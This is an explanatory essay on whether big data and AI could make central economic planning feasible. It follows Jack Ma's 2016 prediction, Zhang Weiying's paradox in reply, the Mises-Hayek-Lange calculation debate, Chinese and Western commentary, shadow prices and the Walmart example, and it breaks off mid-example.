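# Zhang Weiying, Jack Ma and the revived debate over whether data and AI could plan an economy

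## What Ma claimed, what Zhang answered, and the older debate behind them

In a planned economy, a central authority, rather than buyers and sellers, decides what to produce and with which resources. The Soviet Union had one, as did the People's Republic of China for its first thirty years. By the end of the twentieth century, almost all such countries had moved towards markets, and most economists considered the debate settled. Then Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, predicted that big data (the vast records that online shops and payment systems collect) would bring the planned economy back. Zhang Weiying, an economist at Peking University and a well-known Chinese advocate of free markets, argues that the idea is self-defeating because planning would abolish the market that produces the data.

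The argument behind this is a century old. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, trace it to a 1920 article by the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises. Mises considered a state that owns all capital goods, meaning the machines, materials and other things that people use to produce something else. If nobody can buy or sell a lathe or a tonne of steel, neither has a price. Without prices, planners cannot do what Mises called economic calculation, which means comparing the costs and returns of different uses of resources in money. They may know that one bridge design takes more steel and another more labour, but they cannot combine the tonnes and hours into a total cost for each design.

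The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936 and 1937 with a scheme that economists now call market socialism. Wang and Li (2017) write in *Big Data, Platform Economy and Market Competition* that Lange adopted a trial-and-error method from the American economist Fred Taylor. People still choose their jobs and spend their wages as they like, but a Central Planning Board sets the prices of capital goods, and the managers of public plants must use those prices in their accounts. The board raises the price of steel, for example, if plants want more than is available, and lowers it if steel piles up unused. It keeps adjusting prices until shortages and surpluses disappear.

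Friedrich Hayek, a student of Mises, gave his best-known answer in a 1945 essay, "The Use of Knowledge in Society". He argued that the knowledge an economy runs on is scattered among many people and that no single mind ever has it all, a difficulty known as the knowledge problem. In his example, a source of tin fails or somebody finds a profitable new use for the metal. Either way, the price rises and tin users all over the world start to economise, though hardly any of them need to know which event caused it.

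### Ma's prediction

By 2016 Alibaba had something like half a billion users. It was a platform, a company that runs an online marketplace or payment system and records what happens on it, so its founder had reason to think about what those records could be used for.

The fullest English version of Ma's claim appears in Mises Wire's *Will “Big Data” Make a Centrally Planned Economy Possible?*, a critical reply on the website of an American institute that promotes Mises's ideas. Ma told the audience that for a hundred years people had thought the market economy excellent, but that the next three decades would bring a great change and "the planned economy will become increasingly large". He argued that with access to data of every kind, "we may be able to find the invisible hand of the market" (Adam Smith's image for the way trade serves other people's needs without anyone directing it). He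 compared the data to an X-ray or CT machine for the world economy and expected a new theory to come out of it in thirty years.

The most likely occasion for Ma's remark about planning is the 2016 World Zhejiang Entrepreneurs Forum in Shanghai, though Mises Wire mentions only "a recent speech". The forum also marked the thirtieth anniversary of the city's chamber of commerce for people from Zhejiang, Alibaba's home province. A provincial leader's address to the forum, published by Zhejiang Online (2016), refers to an event "three days ago" at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. That conference opened on 16 November, according to China Daily's *What did the big names say during the 3rd WIC?* (2016), so the forum probably took place on the 19th. Ma had also spoken at Wuzhen, where he said that data would become the means of production (the Marxist term for the things people produce with)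 and that the next three decades would be the critical ones. His remark about planning has the same thirty-year horizon, which fits a date in the same week.

Many accounts nevertheless date the exchange to 2017, perhaps because foreign newspapers were discussing it by then. The Financial Times discussed it in a column, part of which survives in Kekenet's *大数据有望让计划经济复活* (2017), a Chinese reprint whose title means roughly "big data may revive the planned economy". The columnist dated the remark to the year before, at "an economic conference", and quoted rather different words. In this version, big data makes the market "smarter", and people learn to forecast and steer it and can thus "finally achieve a planned economy". The two quotations may be loose translations of one speech, or Ma may have made the point more than once.

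The two quotations from Ma differ in substance. If he meant that companies and ministries will forecast demand better than they used to, few economists would object, but few would call the result a planned economy. The medical comparison suits this milder reading, since a doctor who reads a scan learns how the body is doing but does not control the heartbeat. The other quotation is harder to read this way, because in it Ma contrasts the planned economy with the market economy and predicts that the planned one will grow.

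Ma had chances to clear this up in 2017, including at the big data expo in Guiyang, in south-western China, in late May. USITO's *Big Data Expo Held in Guiyang* lists him among the industry representatives at the opening, with the heads of Baidu and Foxconn, and says none of them gave a speech. But Belt and Road Portal's *Digital Economy Drives New Growth* counts 156 activities at the expo, including high-level dialogues, and it remains unclear whether Ma explained the phrase in one of those.

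Ma was clearer in a speech on 10 September that year, at an expo in Wuxi on the "internet of things" (everyday devices with network connections). *物联网和云计算大数据合在一起才是真正的未来* (秋梅, 2017) gives an abridged transcript, in which planning does not come up. Ma again calls data the most important means of production, as coal was in the first technological revolution and oil and electricity were in the second. He says government was a powerful force behind China's growth for the past thirty years, but from now on that force will be entrepreneurship, companies and technology, and the capacity of markets will be the main source of social progress. This is not a retraction, since Ma does not refer to his earlier claim. But it is hard to reconcile with a central authority that decides what to produce, and it makes the milder reading of that claim more likely.

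### Zhang's answer

Zhang was well prepared for this argument. He worked at a Chinese government institute for economic reform in the 1980s and earned a doctorate at Oxford in 1994. *聚焦张维迎* ("Focus on Zhang Weiying"; 李, 许 and colleagues, 2018) reports that he considered himself a mainstream Chicago-school economist for most of his career. In 2008 he gave a paper in Chicago on the rise of China's entrepreneurs, and someone in the audience said it sounded like Hayek. Zhang replied that he had always thought this way. From then on he promoted Mises and Hayek openly, and in 2016 he drew on both in a widely followed debate with his colleague Justin Yifu Lin about whether governments should pick industries to support.

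It is difficult to establish when Zhang first answered Ma. His publication list at the Peking University National School of Development includes 2017 articles on industrial policy, on knowledge and entrepreneurship, and on the market as a "cognitive mechanism", but no title from that year mentions Ma or big data. That autumn he taught a seminar on entrepreneurship, and its outline, Peking University National School of Development's *《市场经济中的企业家精神》研讨班提纲* (2017), has a session on entrepreneurship and the failure of the planned economy. The first class met on 11 September, the day after Ma's speech in Wuxi. The earliest title that takes up the subject directly is an article from late 2021, "Big data cannot replace entrepreneurs". The book that states the argument most compactly came out in Chinese in 2022 and in English in 2024, as *Re-Understanding Entrepreneurship*. If Zhang replied in 2017,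 he may have done so in a talk. There seems to be no record of the two men answering each other face to face or in print, so calling this an "exchange" would overstate what happened.

Zhang writes on page 46 of the English edition that the "big data planned economy is a paradox". He argues that big data come from the countless things people in a market choose to do, and that the data will disappear if a plan is put in place "so that every person follows government decrees". The American economist Donald Boudreaux quotes the passage with approval.

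When a shopper on Taobao, Alibaba's marketplace, compares nine umbrellas and buys the fourth, the company's servers log a choice. The log is informative because the shopper could have picked another umbrella, or none. If a ministry instead allotted one umbrella to each household, the servers could keep logging, but the data would only show planners what they had already decreed. So "disappear" is not quite the right word. There might be as much data as before, but it would no longer show what people want.

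Turning to sellers, Boudreaux adds that the freedom to make and refuse offers in a market encourages some people to try new combinations of resources. Whether others accept or refuse their offers then shows which experiments were worth making. Xu Chenggang, another Chinese economist, made a similar argument in *人工智能、工业革命与制度* (2018) ("Artificial Intelligence, the Industrial Revolution and Institutions"), adding that without markets the incentive to innovate would also suffer.

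Zhang's argument is attractive because it does not depend on how powerful computers are. Faster machines could weaken the objection that planners cannot solve enough equations, but they cannot extract information that the data does not contain. The argument's weak point is its condition that *every person* follows decrees, since few actual proposals for planning go that far.

A planner who abolished the market could still work from Alibaba's existing records. Mises Wire replies that such records only cover past deals and "can not be used to predict the consumer preferences in the future", and that surveys are no better, since people don't spend their money the way they tell pollsters they will. This is too strong, because plenty of demand repeats itself (people who bought rice last month will mostly buy rice this month), and online shops make good money from predicting it. The records would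 be useful at first and then become outdated, slowly for rice and quickly for anything in fashion.

Zhang's wider theory provides a better reason. It is based on entrepreneurial judgement, a decision about an uncertain future that nobody can derive from existing data. For example, there is no sales record for a product that nobody has made yet. 李 and colleagues report Zhang's view that governments have a "cognitive limit" here, in that officials cannot tell where innovation will come from, and if anyone could, shrewd entrepreneurs would do so sooner.

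One of the better illustrations of Zhang's argument comes from Ma. In the Wuxi speech, Ma recalled that Alibaba started its cloud computing business in 2009, when nobody in the company could say what cloud computing would become. They believed in it anyway and kept at it for eight years. A company with more data about Chinese shoppers than almost anyone made one of its biggest decisions on a hunch, and Zhang thinks decisions of this kind can't be derived from data.

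However, in the same speech Ma paired Alibaba's gamble with that of Jiangsu, the province around Wuxi, which took up the internet of things in the same year, when that too was a vague concept. If a province can bet on an unknown future, then a lack of data is not what stops a planner from acting like an entrepreneur. Zhang's answer is about incentives, not data. In his theory of the firm, as 李 and colleagues summarise it, the person who makes the decisions must also carry the risk, by living on what is left after everybody else has received their contractual pay. An official who backs the wrong technology does not lose a fortune. Zhang may well be right, but this part of his case rests on who owns things, which the paradox about data does not settle.

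### Free shoppers, no market for machines

Suppose a government abolishes only the market in capital goods. People still earn money wages, choose their jobs and buy what they like on a platform much like Taobao, but the state owns every factory, machine and tonne of steel, and nobody may trade in them. This is close to Lange's model. Wang and Li quote a passage in which Lange grants that a socialist state could keep rational accounts without letting consumers choose what to buy, but the accounts would then reflect the planners' preferences instead of the consumers'.

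Zhang's paradox is much weaker in this economy. Shoppers still compare, reject and complain instead of following decrees, and the records of what they do are as informative as Alibaba's are today. Some of the data would still be worse. Sellers on a real marketplace decide what to list, what to charge and when to try something unusual. If public plants sell under a board's rules instead, the catalogue will partly reflect the board's own ideas, and shoppers can only choose from what is in it. Even so, a planner would know a great deal about what people want.

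Suppose the platform shows the planner that a certain kettle sells out every week at 100 yuan, so the planner wants to make more of them. The engineers offer two methods that take the same amount of labour. For each kettle, Method A uses 2 kilograms of steel and 1 minute on a pressing machine, while Method B uses 1 kilogram of steel and 6 minutes on the machine. If we assume for now that a minute on the machine is worth 1 yuan, which method is cheaper?

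| If a kilogram of steel is worth | Steel and machine cost, method A | Steel and machine cost, method B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 yuan | 21 yuan | 16 yuan |
| 4 yuan | 9 yuan | 10 yuan |

Method B is better if a kilogram of steel is worth more than five minutes on the machine, and method A is better if it is worth less. The shopping data are the same in both rows. The planner may know to the minute when people in Chengdu buy kettles and still be unable to choose between the methods, because the choice depends on what else the steel and the machine could be used for, such as bridges or car doors. In a market, bridge builders and car makers would bid for them, and the bids would give the planner their relative value. Mises objected in 1920 that nobody can make such bids in a planned economy, and still having the shopping data does not answer his objection.

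Lange would say that the board could soon find the missing price. If it set the price of steel too low, at 4 yuan, plants across the country would choose the method that uses more steel, and the warehouses would empty. The board would then raise the price until supply matched demand. This is a serious reply, and it also suggests that such an economy would create its own data, since the board would learn something about what its plants can use from each shortage or surplus.

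The British economist Lionel Robbins, in Wang and Li's summary, objected that Lange's board would need millions of figures and calculations, and that conditions would change before it finished, so it would have to keep starting again. Progress in computing could weaken this objection more than any of the others. Mises replied, according to 李 and colleagues, that no imitation market in capital goods can work, because real prices move when people seek profit with their own property. Lange's managers calculate with prices set by someone else and have no personal stake in spotting that steel is about to become scarce. Zhang argued much the same about China's state-owned companies in the 1990s. The officials who appoint the managers, he said, do not bear the consequences of a bad choice, so they have little reason to look for people with real entrepreneurial ability.

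Mises's followers and Hayek disagree about whether complete knowledge would be enough to plan an economy. The Mises Wire article ends by quoting the economist Joseph Salerno, for whom even "literally all the knowledge in the world" would not let someone allocate resources sensibly without competitive prices for the things that go into production. Hayek's 1945 essay grants that if one mind had all the relevant facts, including every technique and every alternative use of steel, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic, and the solution would include the worth of a kilogram of steel. But he argued that no mind ever has all those facts. Ma's data could not replace prices on Salerno's view, however much of it there was, whereas Hayek's argument makes it important what the data contain. A record of kettle sales does not contain what the foreman at the car plant knows about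 managing with less steel.

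## How the exchange was received in China and abroad

The contents of the data were also a main point of dispute among the Chinese scholars who took up Ma's claim. The best guide to their arguments is *Big Data: Reshape the "New Planned Economy" or Improve the Socialist Market Economy?* by Zhu Jiantian and He Yanxia (2020), who work at a school of Marxism in Sichuan. They call Ma's prediction and the criticism by Zhang and other economists the most conspicuous event in a revived debate over planning.

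Zhu Jiantian and He Yanxia also confirm that Ma made his remark at the Shanghai forum in November 2016, and they report that he explained the phrase in Guiyang the following May. They write that the phrase was vague and that Zhang and others had criticised it. Ma told the audience that big data makes the market "smarter", so that planning and forecasting become possible, and that he did not mean the traditional socialist planned economy. Zhu and He take this to mean the plans that a company like Alibaba can make from its own records.

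That makes the milder reading of Ma much more likely than the stronger one, at least as an account of what he was willing to defend by 2017. It also suggests that Zhang had objected by May of that year, though no text by Zhang is cited.

### A state platform in the middle

Wang and Li worked out a detailed design for a "plan-oriented market economy", which combines planning with markets, and explained it by describing an airport. Their article appeared in a Chinese Marxist journal early in 2017 and in English that summer. They cite neither Ma nor Zhang, so they were joining the same discussion rather than replying to either man.

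The state owns the airport. Air traffic controllers assign take-off and landing times by mandatory plan, and the airport's operator sets standards and collects information about flights and passengers. The airlines, which may be public or private, compete for customers and decide whether to add flights based on how full previous ones were.

In the national version, three state-owned platforms run the markets for data, online shopping and finance, and each holds shares in the others. They put keeping the economy running smoothly ahead of profit. For niche goods, sellers post offers, and production starts only after customers place orders. For mass-market goods, the platforms use data on what people browse, buy and earn, and where they travel, to forecast demand and publish monthly, quarterly and yearly catalogues of what the country should produce. Manufacturers treat the catalogues as guidance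 and continue to compete.

A kettle factory in this system might read that demand will rise next quarter, but it would decide for itself how to respond. This is hardly a planned economy in the usual sense, since no central authority tells the factory what to make. Zhang's paradox is also a weak objection here, because shoppers still choose freely. Mises's objection still applies to raw materials and energy, because Wang and Li want state rules and state-owned capital to lead their pricing, and those prices feed into the cost of nearly everything else.

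The airport is also a rather convenient example. Controllers ration one scarce thing, runway time, while aircraft, fuel and pilots are priced by markets outside the airport. Someone planning a whole economy would have no outside markets to supply those prices.

Wang and Li argue that platforms tend towards monopoly anyway, because buyers and sellers attract each other, so a state "super-monopoly" acting for the public is more legitimate than a private one. But the platforms they propose would also set the conditions for entering the market, police the quality of goods and recommend favoured new industries to customers, and one of them would arrange finance. The kettle maker may ignore the catalogue, but the people who publish it can still decide whether shoppers see the kettle.

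Zhu Jiantian and He Yanxia object to this in an article from a school of Marxism. They argue that letting a super-monopolist direct the flows of information, goods and capital would amount to abolishing the market, and they predict that it would lead to what Hayek called the road to serfdom.

Zhu Jiantian and He Yanxia are just as critical of another defence of planning, a 2017 article by Wang Feng. Wang argued that data is public and shareable by nature, so private ownership of the means of production would give way as data became more important. Zhu and He reply that Alibaba, Tencent and JD.com (another large online retailer) all treat their data as a commercial weapon and would love to monopolise it. They add that data cannot replace factories and materials, and call the belief that it can "data fetishism".

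Zhu Jiantian and He Yanxia's most useful contribution is a better version of Zhang's paradox. They accept that planning which destroys the market also destroys the data it relies on, but they think it unfair to use this against people who want to keep a market. They then point out that as planning expands and the market shrinks, the plan has less and less market information to run on. This version fixes the weak point in Zhang's, which needed every person to follow government decrees. But it also makes the problem a question of degree. A small amount of planning might destroy very little information, and Zhu and He do not estimate how much is too much.

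They don't side with the free-market camp either, and accuse some of its members of "market infantilism". They dispute the claim that socialism and information technology are incompatible, saying that the American military built the early internet and that large private companies have grown quickly in China. They want the government to use data to inform and regulate a market economy, in particular by building a shared data platform with companies and trade bodies, so that small firms have better information when they compete with Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent.

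Since 2013, official Party doctrine has held that the market plays the "decisive role" in allocating resources. Zhu Jiantian and He Yanxia use this formula against the new planners, while Wang and Li quote it in support of their own scheme.

### Could a government know enough?

Much of what people know is tacit knowledge, which they act on but can't fully put into words or numbers. Wang and Li read Hayek as arguing that planners could not gather it, and reply that online shops already capture some of it by predicting people's habits from years of purchases, page views and journeys. They have a point about shoppers, whose clicks can reveal tastes they couldn't describe, such as which umbrellas they like. But the car-plant foreman's skill at managing with less steel produces little or no data of this kind.

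Xu Chenggang's 2018 essay distinguishes "hard" data, which someone can measure and pass on, from "soft" data, which nobody can. In one of his examples, wine producers pay for panels of expert tasters because no instrument can measure how a wine tastes to each person. In another, a venture capitalist judges a founder partly on impressions that are never recorded. A machine can learn only from hard data, and Xu adds that it learns from the past, so its imitation of human behaviour fails when the setting changes.

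Xu thought that nobody could train a machine to have intuition, but machines now do a lot of work that people used to attribute to intuition. Xu's distinction between hard and soft data holds up better, because even a more capable machine can't learn from an impression that nobody recorded. But more can now be recorded, and Xu's argument weakens as soft data becomes hard.

He Da'an and Yang Yijun (2018) are far more hopeful about what a government could find out. Their article, *Research on the Thinking Mode of Government Macro Regulation in Big Data Era*, is a response to the exchange in the strict sense because it discusses Ma by name. It also cites Xu and a Sina Finance item of 7 December 2016 whose title presents Ma and another economist, Qian Yingyi, as opponents. If the date is right, Ma had a prominent opponent other than Zhang within three weeks of the Shanghai speech.

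He Da'an and Yang Yijun write that industrial-age governments relied on partial and sometimes distorted figures from the provinces, and filled the gaps with their own judgement. Planned economies, they write, made things worse by treating limited information as if it were complete. They think a government could do better by pooling data from every industry and using machine learning to find the relationships in them. It might one day have complete and accurate information, and could then make policy without subjective judgement.

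Even so, they stop well short of making a case for planning. They argue that a planned economy would have to allocate resources precisely, so that supply equals demand both in total and for each kind of product, and would have to forecast supply and demand for the next period. They call this condition a death sentence for the planned economy. They allow that extremely advanced technology might one day lift it, but write that present-day society lacks the technical basis. If a few sectors did become plannable, they expect the surrounding markets to force those sectors back to ordinary pricing.

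He Da'an and Yang Yijun set an oddly high standard for planning by requiring complete information. Markets work even though shops regularly misjudge demand, and a planner would only have to do as well as a market to answer Mises and Hayek. But complete information also seems further off than He and Yang allow, since even a perfect record of this year does not contain next year's inventions. Xu concedes that a plan could handle production and distribution if all technology stopped changing and factories only repeated old products.

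Policy without judgement is even harder to imagine. As Xu explains, designers have to give a machine an objective function, a formula that scores the possible outcomes, before it can search for the best one. That is easy enough for chess, driving, or a company that wants profit. The objective of a national economy is everybody's welfare, which depends on wants that only the people themselves know, often not until they see the product. A government that picked a formula anyway would be using its own judgement about what matters, and the data were supposed to replace that judgement.

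Xu's other argument is about institutions, and it applies even where people buy and sell as normal. People who expect their data to be used against them hold back or pretend, so the records become less accurate. Xu's historical example is the famine during the Great Leap Forward, Mao's industrialisation campaign of the late 1950s. Information failed to travel then because the political system made it dangerous to report a bad harvest, not because the technology was lacking.

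Xu does not trust large companies with the data either. In *China Should Learn From History Before Embracing AI*, a shorter English article, Xu warns that governments and "large, monopolistic companies" may both try to use big data to control society and replace the market. The Chinese essay names Alibaba and Tencent among the organisations that collect data on this scale. Xu's defence of the market therefore does not extend to Ma's company, and it would also count against Wang and Li's state monopoly. Xu does not name Ma or Zhang as a party to the argument, and the English article refers only to "some prominent figures".

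Zhu Haijiu and Wang Dongliang (2023), in *The Micro-foundation of the Digital Economy*, attack He Da'an and Yang Yijun by name. All four were at the same university in Hangzhou, Alibaba's home city. Zhu and Wang start from Hayek's theory that the brain sorts each new signal through connections formed by past experience. Two people can therefore look at the same figures and learn different things. For example, if two clothes sellers on Taobao both see that coats are selling badly, one might order fewer coats, while the other decides that customers are tired of wool and bets on raincoats.

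The figures don't show who is right. Zhu Haijiu and Wang Dongliang argue that the sellers first use prices to estimate what each course might earn, and only then can they sensibly ask which data or technology would help. Data have no value until somebody makes that judgement. This extends Mises's objection, because collecting data also uses resources. A shop could film every customer, but whether the footage is worth having depends on what the cameras and analysts cost and what the extra sales bring in. A planner without prices would not know how much data to collect.

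That is a good point, but the article has two weaknesses. Zhu Haijiu and Wang Dongliang stretch the word "data" to cover products, services and even laws, which makes some of their claims about data hard to dispute and not very informative. They also make their opponents, He Da'an and Yang Yijun, sound keener on planning than they were. He and Yang had considered the possibility but decided that the world was nowhere near it.

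He Da'an (2023) distanced himself further from the idea in *The Future Development of Digital Economy and the Vision of Market-typed Planned Economy*. In this vision, firms obtain complete information and advanced technology plays the leading role in allocating resources. He Da'an contrasts this with the old kind of planning, in which officials made decisions off the top of their heads. He describes the idea as theoretically interesting but without practical meaning for a considerable time, and adds that discussing it does not imply support for a planned economy. If firms do the planning, it is not obvious why the term "planned economy" is needed. The idea is closer to Ma's explanation in Guiyang than to anything Lange proposed.

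### Ma without Zhang

John Thornhill, the Financial Times's innovation editor, wrote the September 2017 column that quoted Ma. Lewis (2017), in *Should central planners with big data be given another chance?*, gives its headline as "The Big Data revolution will not set the planned economy free", but the title of the Chinese reprint means the opposite, that big data may revive the planned economy.

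Thornhill's argument, as Lewis summarises it, is more careful than either. Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, could not follow an economy spanning eleven time zones, and Thornhill asks whether a planner with modern data might do better. He mentions two Chinese researchers and the airport comparison, so he evidently had Wang and Li in mind. He is doubtful because having data is different from using it well, as failed government IT projects show. He also has doubts about innovation, because consumers can hardly signal demand for a product that doesn't exist yet. Zhang makes the same point about entrepreneurs, but Lewis's summary doesn't mention him.

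Ten days later the American website Boing Boing covered Wang and Li's article under the heading *Chinese economists say Big Data can replace markets in planned economies* (2017). The heading overstated their proposal, which keeps markets in which firms under every kind of ownership compete. The website compared their ideas with those of Western left-wing writers such as Peter Frase and Paul Mason.

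*100 years after the Russian Revolution*, a comment from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, also gets the scheme wrong. It describes a market that relies on big monopolistic platforms like Alibaba, but Wang and Li wanted the state to own the platforms. A reader would think that Ma and the two economists were proposing roughly the same thing. The comment is fairer to Ma, noting that he did not openly defend central planning, whereas Mises Wire grouped him with the "technical socialists".

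English-language readers were unlikely to come across Zhang. Neither the Elcano comment nor the Mises Wire article mentions him, although the latter defends the economist whose ideas he was promoting in China. When the Wall Street Journal's Andrew Browne quoted Ma's prediction in 2017, he drew the opposing argument from "Western free-market theory" and the American book *Why Nations Fail*, at least in the extract on The Lowdown Blog (2017). Readers could easily conclude that China was for planning and the West against it, although some of the sharpest objections were Chinese.

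In 2018 the Washington Post published *AI Will Spell The End Of Capitalism* by Feng Xiang, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing who advocated planning much more clearly than Ma had. Feng argues that AI under market forces will create an oligopoly of "data billionaires" and mass unemployment. As Boing Boing's *Chinese law professor* (2018) summarises it, shareholders insist that companies replace workers with machines and pass on the gains, until a tiny elite has all the money and the economy collapses. Feng thinks China's socialist market economy could avoid this if AI allocated resources by analysing big data.

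Much of this concerns who gets the wealth, which is a different question from whether anyone can plan production. AI could make a few people enormously rich and still be useless as a planner, in which case the remedy might be a tax. On planning itself, Feng writes that AI offers "for the first time, a real alternative to the market signals", because it can manage complex systems through feedback. But feedback depends on measurement, as a thermostat depends on a thermometer, and a planner would have to measure how much other people would give up for the same tonne of steel. Prices provide that information in a market, so Feng's alternative would have to get it from another source.

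Robson and Tosi make a similar reply in *AI and Political Economy*, using water as an example. Everybody needs water, but nobody can work out how much it is worth without knowing how people value the things they would give up to have more of it. Their broader claim, that a planning AI would have to track the relevant thoughts of everyone in the world economy in real time, is less convincing, because markets manage reasonably well without anyone doing that. They add a newer difficulty, that such an AI would also have to predict other AIs that were predicting it.

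The American writer David Brin (2018) read Feng's essay as a case for control by an all-powerful party-state and found it thoughtful but "ultimately wrongheaded". Quillette's *Will AI Spell the End of Capitalism?* (2022) discussed the essay four years later. English readers encountered Zhang mainly through other subjects. Sinification's *The Industrial Policy Debate of 2016*, for example, presents him through his argument with Justin Yifu Lin. Xu's article, available in English, gave readers abroad a Chinese economist's case against data-driven planning, but it did not mention that Ma and Zhang disagreed.

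## Whether large firms and AI reopen the case for planning

Even a planner with excellent data would have to turn it into production orders, and computers are very good at that. Suppose an economy makes only steel and electric power. Making one unit of steel uses up 0.2 units of steel and 0.4 units of power. Making one unit of power uses up 0.3 units of steel and 0.1 units of power. Households want 60 units of each. If S and P are the total amounts of steel and power to produce, then

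S = 0.2S + 0.3P + 60

P = 0.4S + 0.1P + 60

The solution is 120 units of each. Industry uses up half of everything and households get the other half.

The method works for any number of goods. *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024) reports a projection by Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist who supports planning, that a supercomputer could calculate a five-year plan for 200 million products in 22 minutes. So far researchers have only run such programs on small test economies, and separate plans for every plant would take longer. But even a calculation a hundred times longer would take only a day and a half. Robbins's worry that planners would never finish their calculations is now much less convincing.

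Getting accurate figures is a bigger problem. If the steelworks actually uses 0.3 units of steel for each unit it makes, the same plan leaves households with 48 units of steel instead of 60. The manager of the steelworks may know the true figure but has a reason to exaggerate it, because a higher figure brings a larger allotment. Somebody also has to find out that households want 60 units.

Computers can also help to choose between production methods, which Mises thought impossible without a market. Suppose the kettle factory can make a kettle by method A, which uses 2 kilograms of steel and 1 minute on the machine, or by method B, which uses 1 kilogram and 6 minutes. It has 1,000 kilograms of steel and 2,700 minutes. Linear programming, a mathematical technique for getting the most out of limited resources, shows that the factory should make 300 kettles by method A and 400 by method B. With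 another 11 kilograms of steel it could make five more kettles, and with another 11 minutes it could make one more. So a kilogram of steel is worth five minutes on the machine, although nobody has bought or sold either. Economists call this kind of value a shadow price. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich worked on such values for the country's planners.

Boettke and Candela (2023) are unimpressed by such proposals in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*. They begin with a longer quotation from Jack Ma, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Will AI Make a Planned Economy Feasible?* (2023), that contains both versions of his remark. They reply that anyone who assumes perfect knowledge and no change has assumed the problem away. People need prices because conditions keep changing and nobody knows in advance which methods will pay.

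Dapprich and Greenwood answer that the computer can start with a long list of methods that engineers think possible and find out which ones are economical, so it can do some of the sorting that Boettke and Candela say only a market can do. Dapprich and Greenwood are right about this, and shadow prices could also guide local managers who know things the planners don't. But someone has to invent the methods first, and they admit that the proposals do not directly explain why anybody in such an economy would go to the trouble of inventing method C.

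### Planning inside Walmart

In *The People's Republic of Walmart* (2019), the socialist writers Leigh Phillips and Michal Rozworski argue that planning on a huge scale already works, because giant companies do it every day. Walmart's headquarters, for example, decides where toothpaste goes instead of having its stores bid against each other for it.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) describes how Walmart's managers at headquarters, rather than those in its stores, came to decide what each store would stock and how much of it. In 1987 Walmart started linking its stores to headquarters by satellite, so managers at headquarters could follow each product's sales as they happened. By 1991 it had a system that generated each store's orders automatically and shared sales data with suppliers.

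Phillips and Rozworski contrast Walmart with Sears, an American department store chain that created an internal market. The investor Eddie Lampert split Sears into dozens of units, which had their own profit accounts and had to bargain with one another for services. The units pursued their own results at the company's expense, and Sears filed for bankruptcy in 2018. It had other troubles, including online competition and neglected stores, so it's hard to tell how much damage the internal market did. But Sears is a good example of how wasteful it can be to make colleagues trade with each other.

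Economists who favour markets had explained this long before Sears tried it. As Boettke and colleagues recount, Ronald Coase was a student in London in the 1930s when a lecture on the calculation debate left him wondering why companies plan if planning works so badly, and why, if it works in a company, it wouldn't work in a whole country. His answer was that using a market has costs, because people must find each other, negotiate and write contracts. A company saves these costs by giving orders, but orders have their own costs, which grow as the company does. So it makes sense for Walmart to direct its own warehouses but buy its toothpaste from somebody else.

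Like Wang and Li's airport, Walmart plans using outside prices for everything from lorries to diesel. If it plans badly, it loses money, and eventually its buildings and workers go to companies that can use them better, as happened with Sears. A national planner who made the same mistake as Sears would have no competitors to lose customers to. Boettke and colleagues add that nobody can know beforehand how many companies an economy should have, and that central planners assume the answer is one.

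I think this reply defeats the claim that Walmart is a small planned economy. But the book refutes the cruder belief that central direction must break down once an organisation has millions of products and about two million employees.

### Morozov's third way

Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, argues in "Digital Socialism? The Calculation Debate in the Age of Big Data" (*New Left Review*, 2019) that the choice between markets and central planning is left over from the Cold War.

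Morozov takes a surprising amount from Hayek. He accepts Hayek's account of how prices work, but points out that it depends on everyone understanding that businesses try to cut costs and make a profit, and on people learning from advertising, the press and each other's reputations before they buy anything. He also takes seriously Hayek's later idea that competition is a way of discovering things, such as new tastes and cheaper methods, but denies that it is the only way.

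Morozov's main target among the market enthusiasts is *Reinventing Capitalism in the Age of Big Data*, by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Thomas Ramge. They expect data to take over from prices. In one of their examples, an app uses data on which frying pan you last bought and what you disliked about it to find you a better one and negotiate the price. Morozov replies that shoppers have always used information besides the price, so the app improves an old practice instead of replacing the price system. He also thinks competition can hide knowledge, as when energy and drug companies pay for research that confuses the issue.

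Morozov also criticizes central planners. He sees little point in using faster computers to set prices for Lange's planning board, and he expects any central bureaucracy to develop interests of its own. Boettke and colleagues nevertheless list him as a defender of "technosocialism", which is rather misleading.

Morozov wants public control of the "feedback infrastructure", the systems that collect and process data about what people do. He describes three uses for it, two of which already have small-scale examples. One is to match people who have a problem with people who can solve it, as hackathons do when volunteer programmers help charities. Another is to share things out without prices, as hospitals do when they match kidney donors with patients. He admits that sharing without prices gets harder when there are many people with vague preferences and nothing ready to hand out.

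The American economist Daniel Saros proposes the third use, which is the closest to an economic plan. Before each production period, people rank the products they want in a General Catalogue, a sort of public Amazon, and say how many they expect to need. They earn bonuses for sticking to their predictions and for asking for less than average. Worker-run producers then use these requests to list the materials they need. They set their own prices, but only to clear their stock, since their pay does not depend on sales or profits. They earn bonuses for good customer ratings.

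This would collect useful information about kettles, but it is much less clear how it would decide whether the kettle makers or the car makers should get the last tonne of steel. Both can register a need for it, and at least in Morozov's account, neither loses anything by asking for too much. The catalogue could be combined with shadow prices, but then somebody would have to run the central calculation that he wants to avoid. The bonuses for predictable shopping also seem likely to work against new products, because people can't register a need for something they have never heard of.

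Morozov has since turned to other questions. STICERD's *Socialism after AI* (2026), the announcement of his October 2026 lecture in London, describes a shift from calculation to creativity and experimentation, and raises the question of who controls the systems through which societies learn and make things.

### How AI could move decisions to headquarters

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig address tacit knowledge, which Morozov says little about. They think AI can turn much of it into data. For example, a camera and a language model can capture what a good salesperson does, even if the salesperson can't explain it. The firm can then send a copy to headquarters at almost no cost. They use a model to show how this affects who should be in charge.

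In a hypothetical chain of two cafés, each manager can put effort into learning what the neighbourhood likes. No contract can specify this effort in advance, so the managers and headquarters bargain over the proceeds afterwards. Whoever owns the ovens has a stronger position because they can threaten to take them away.

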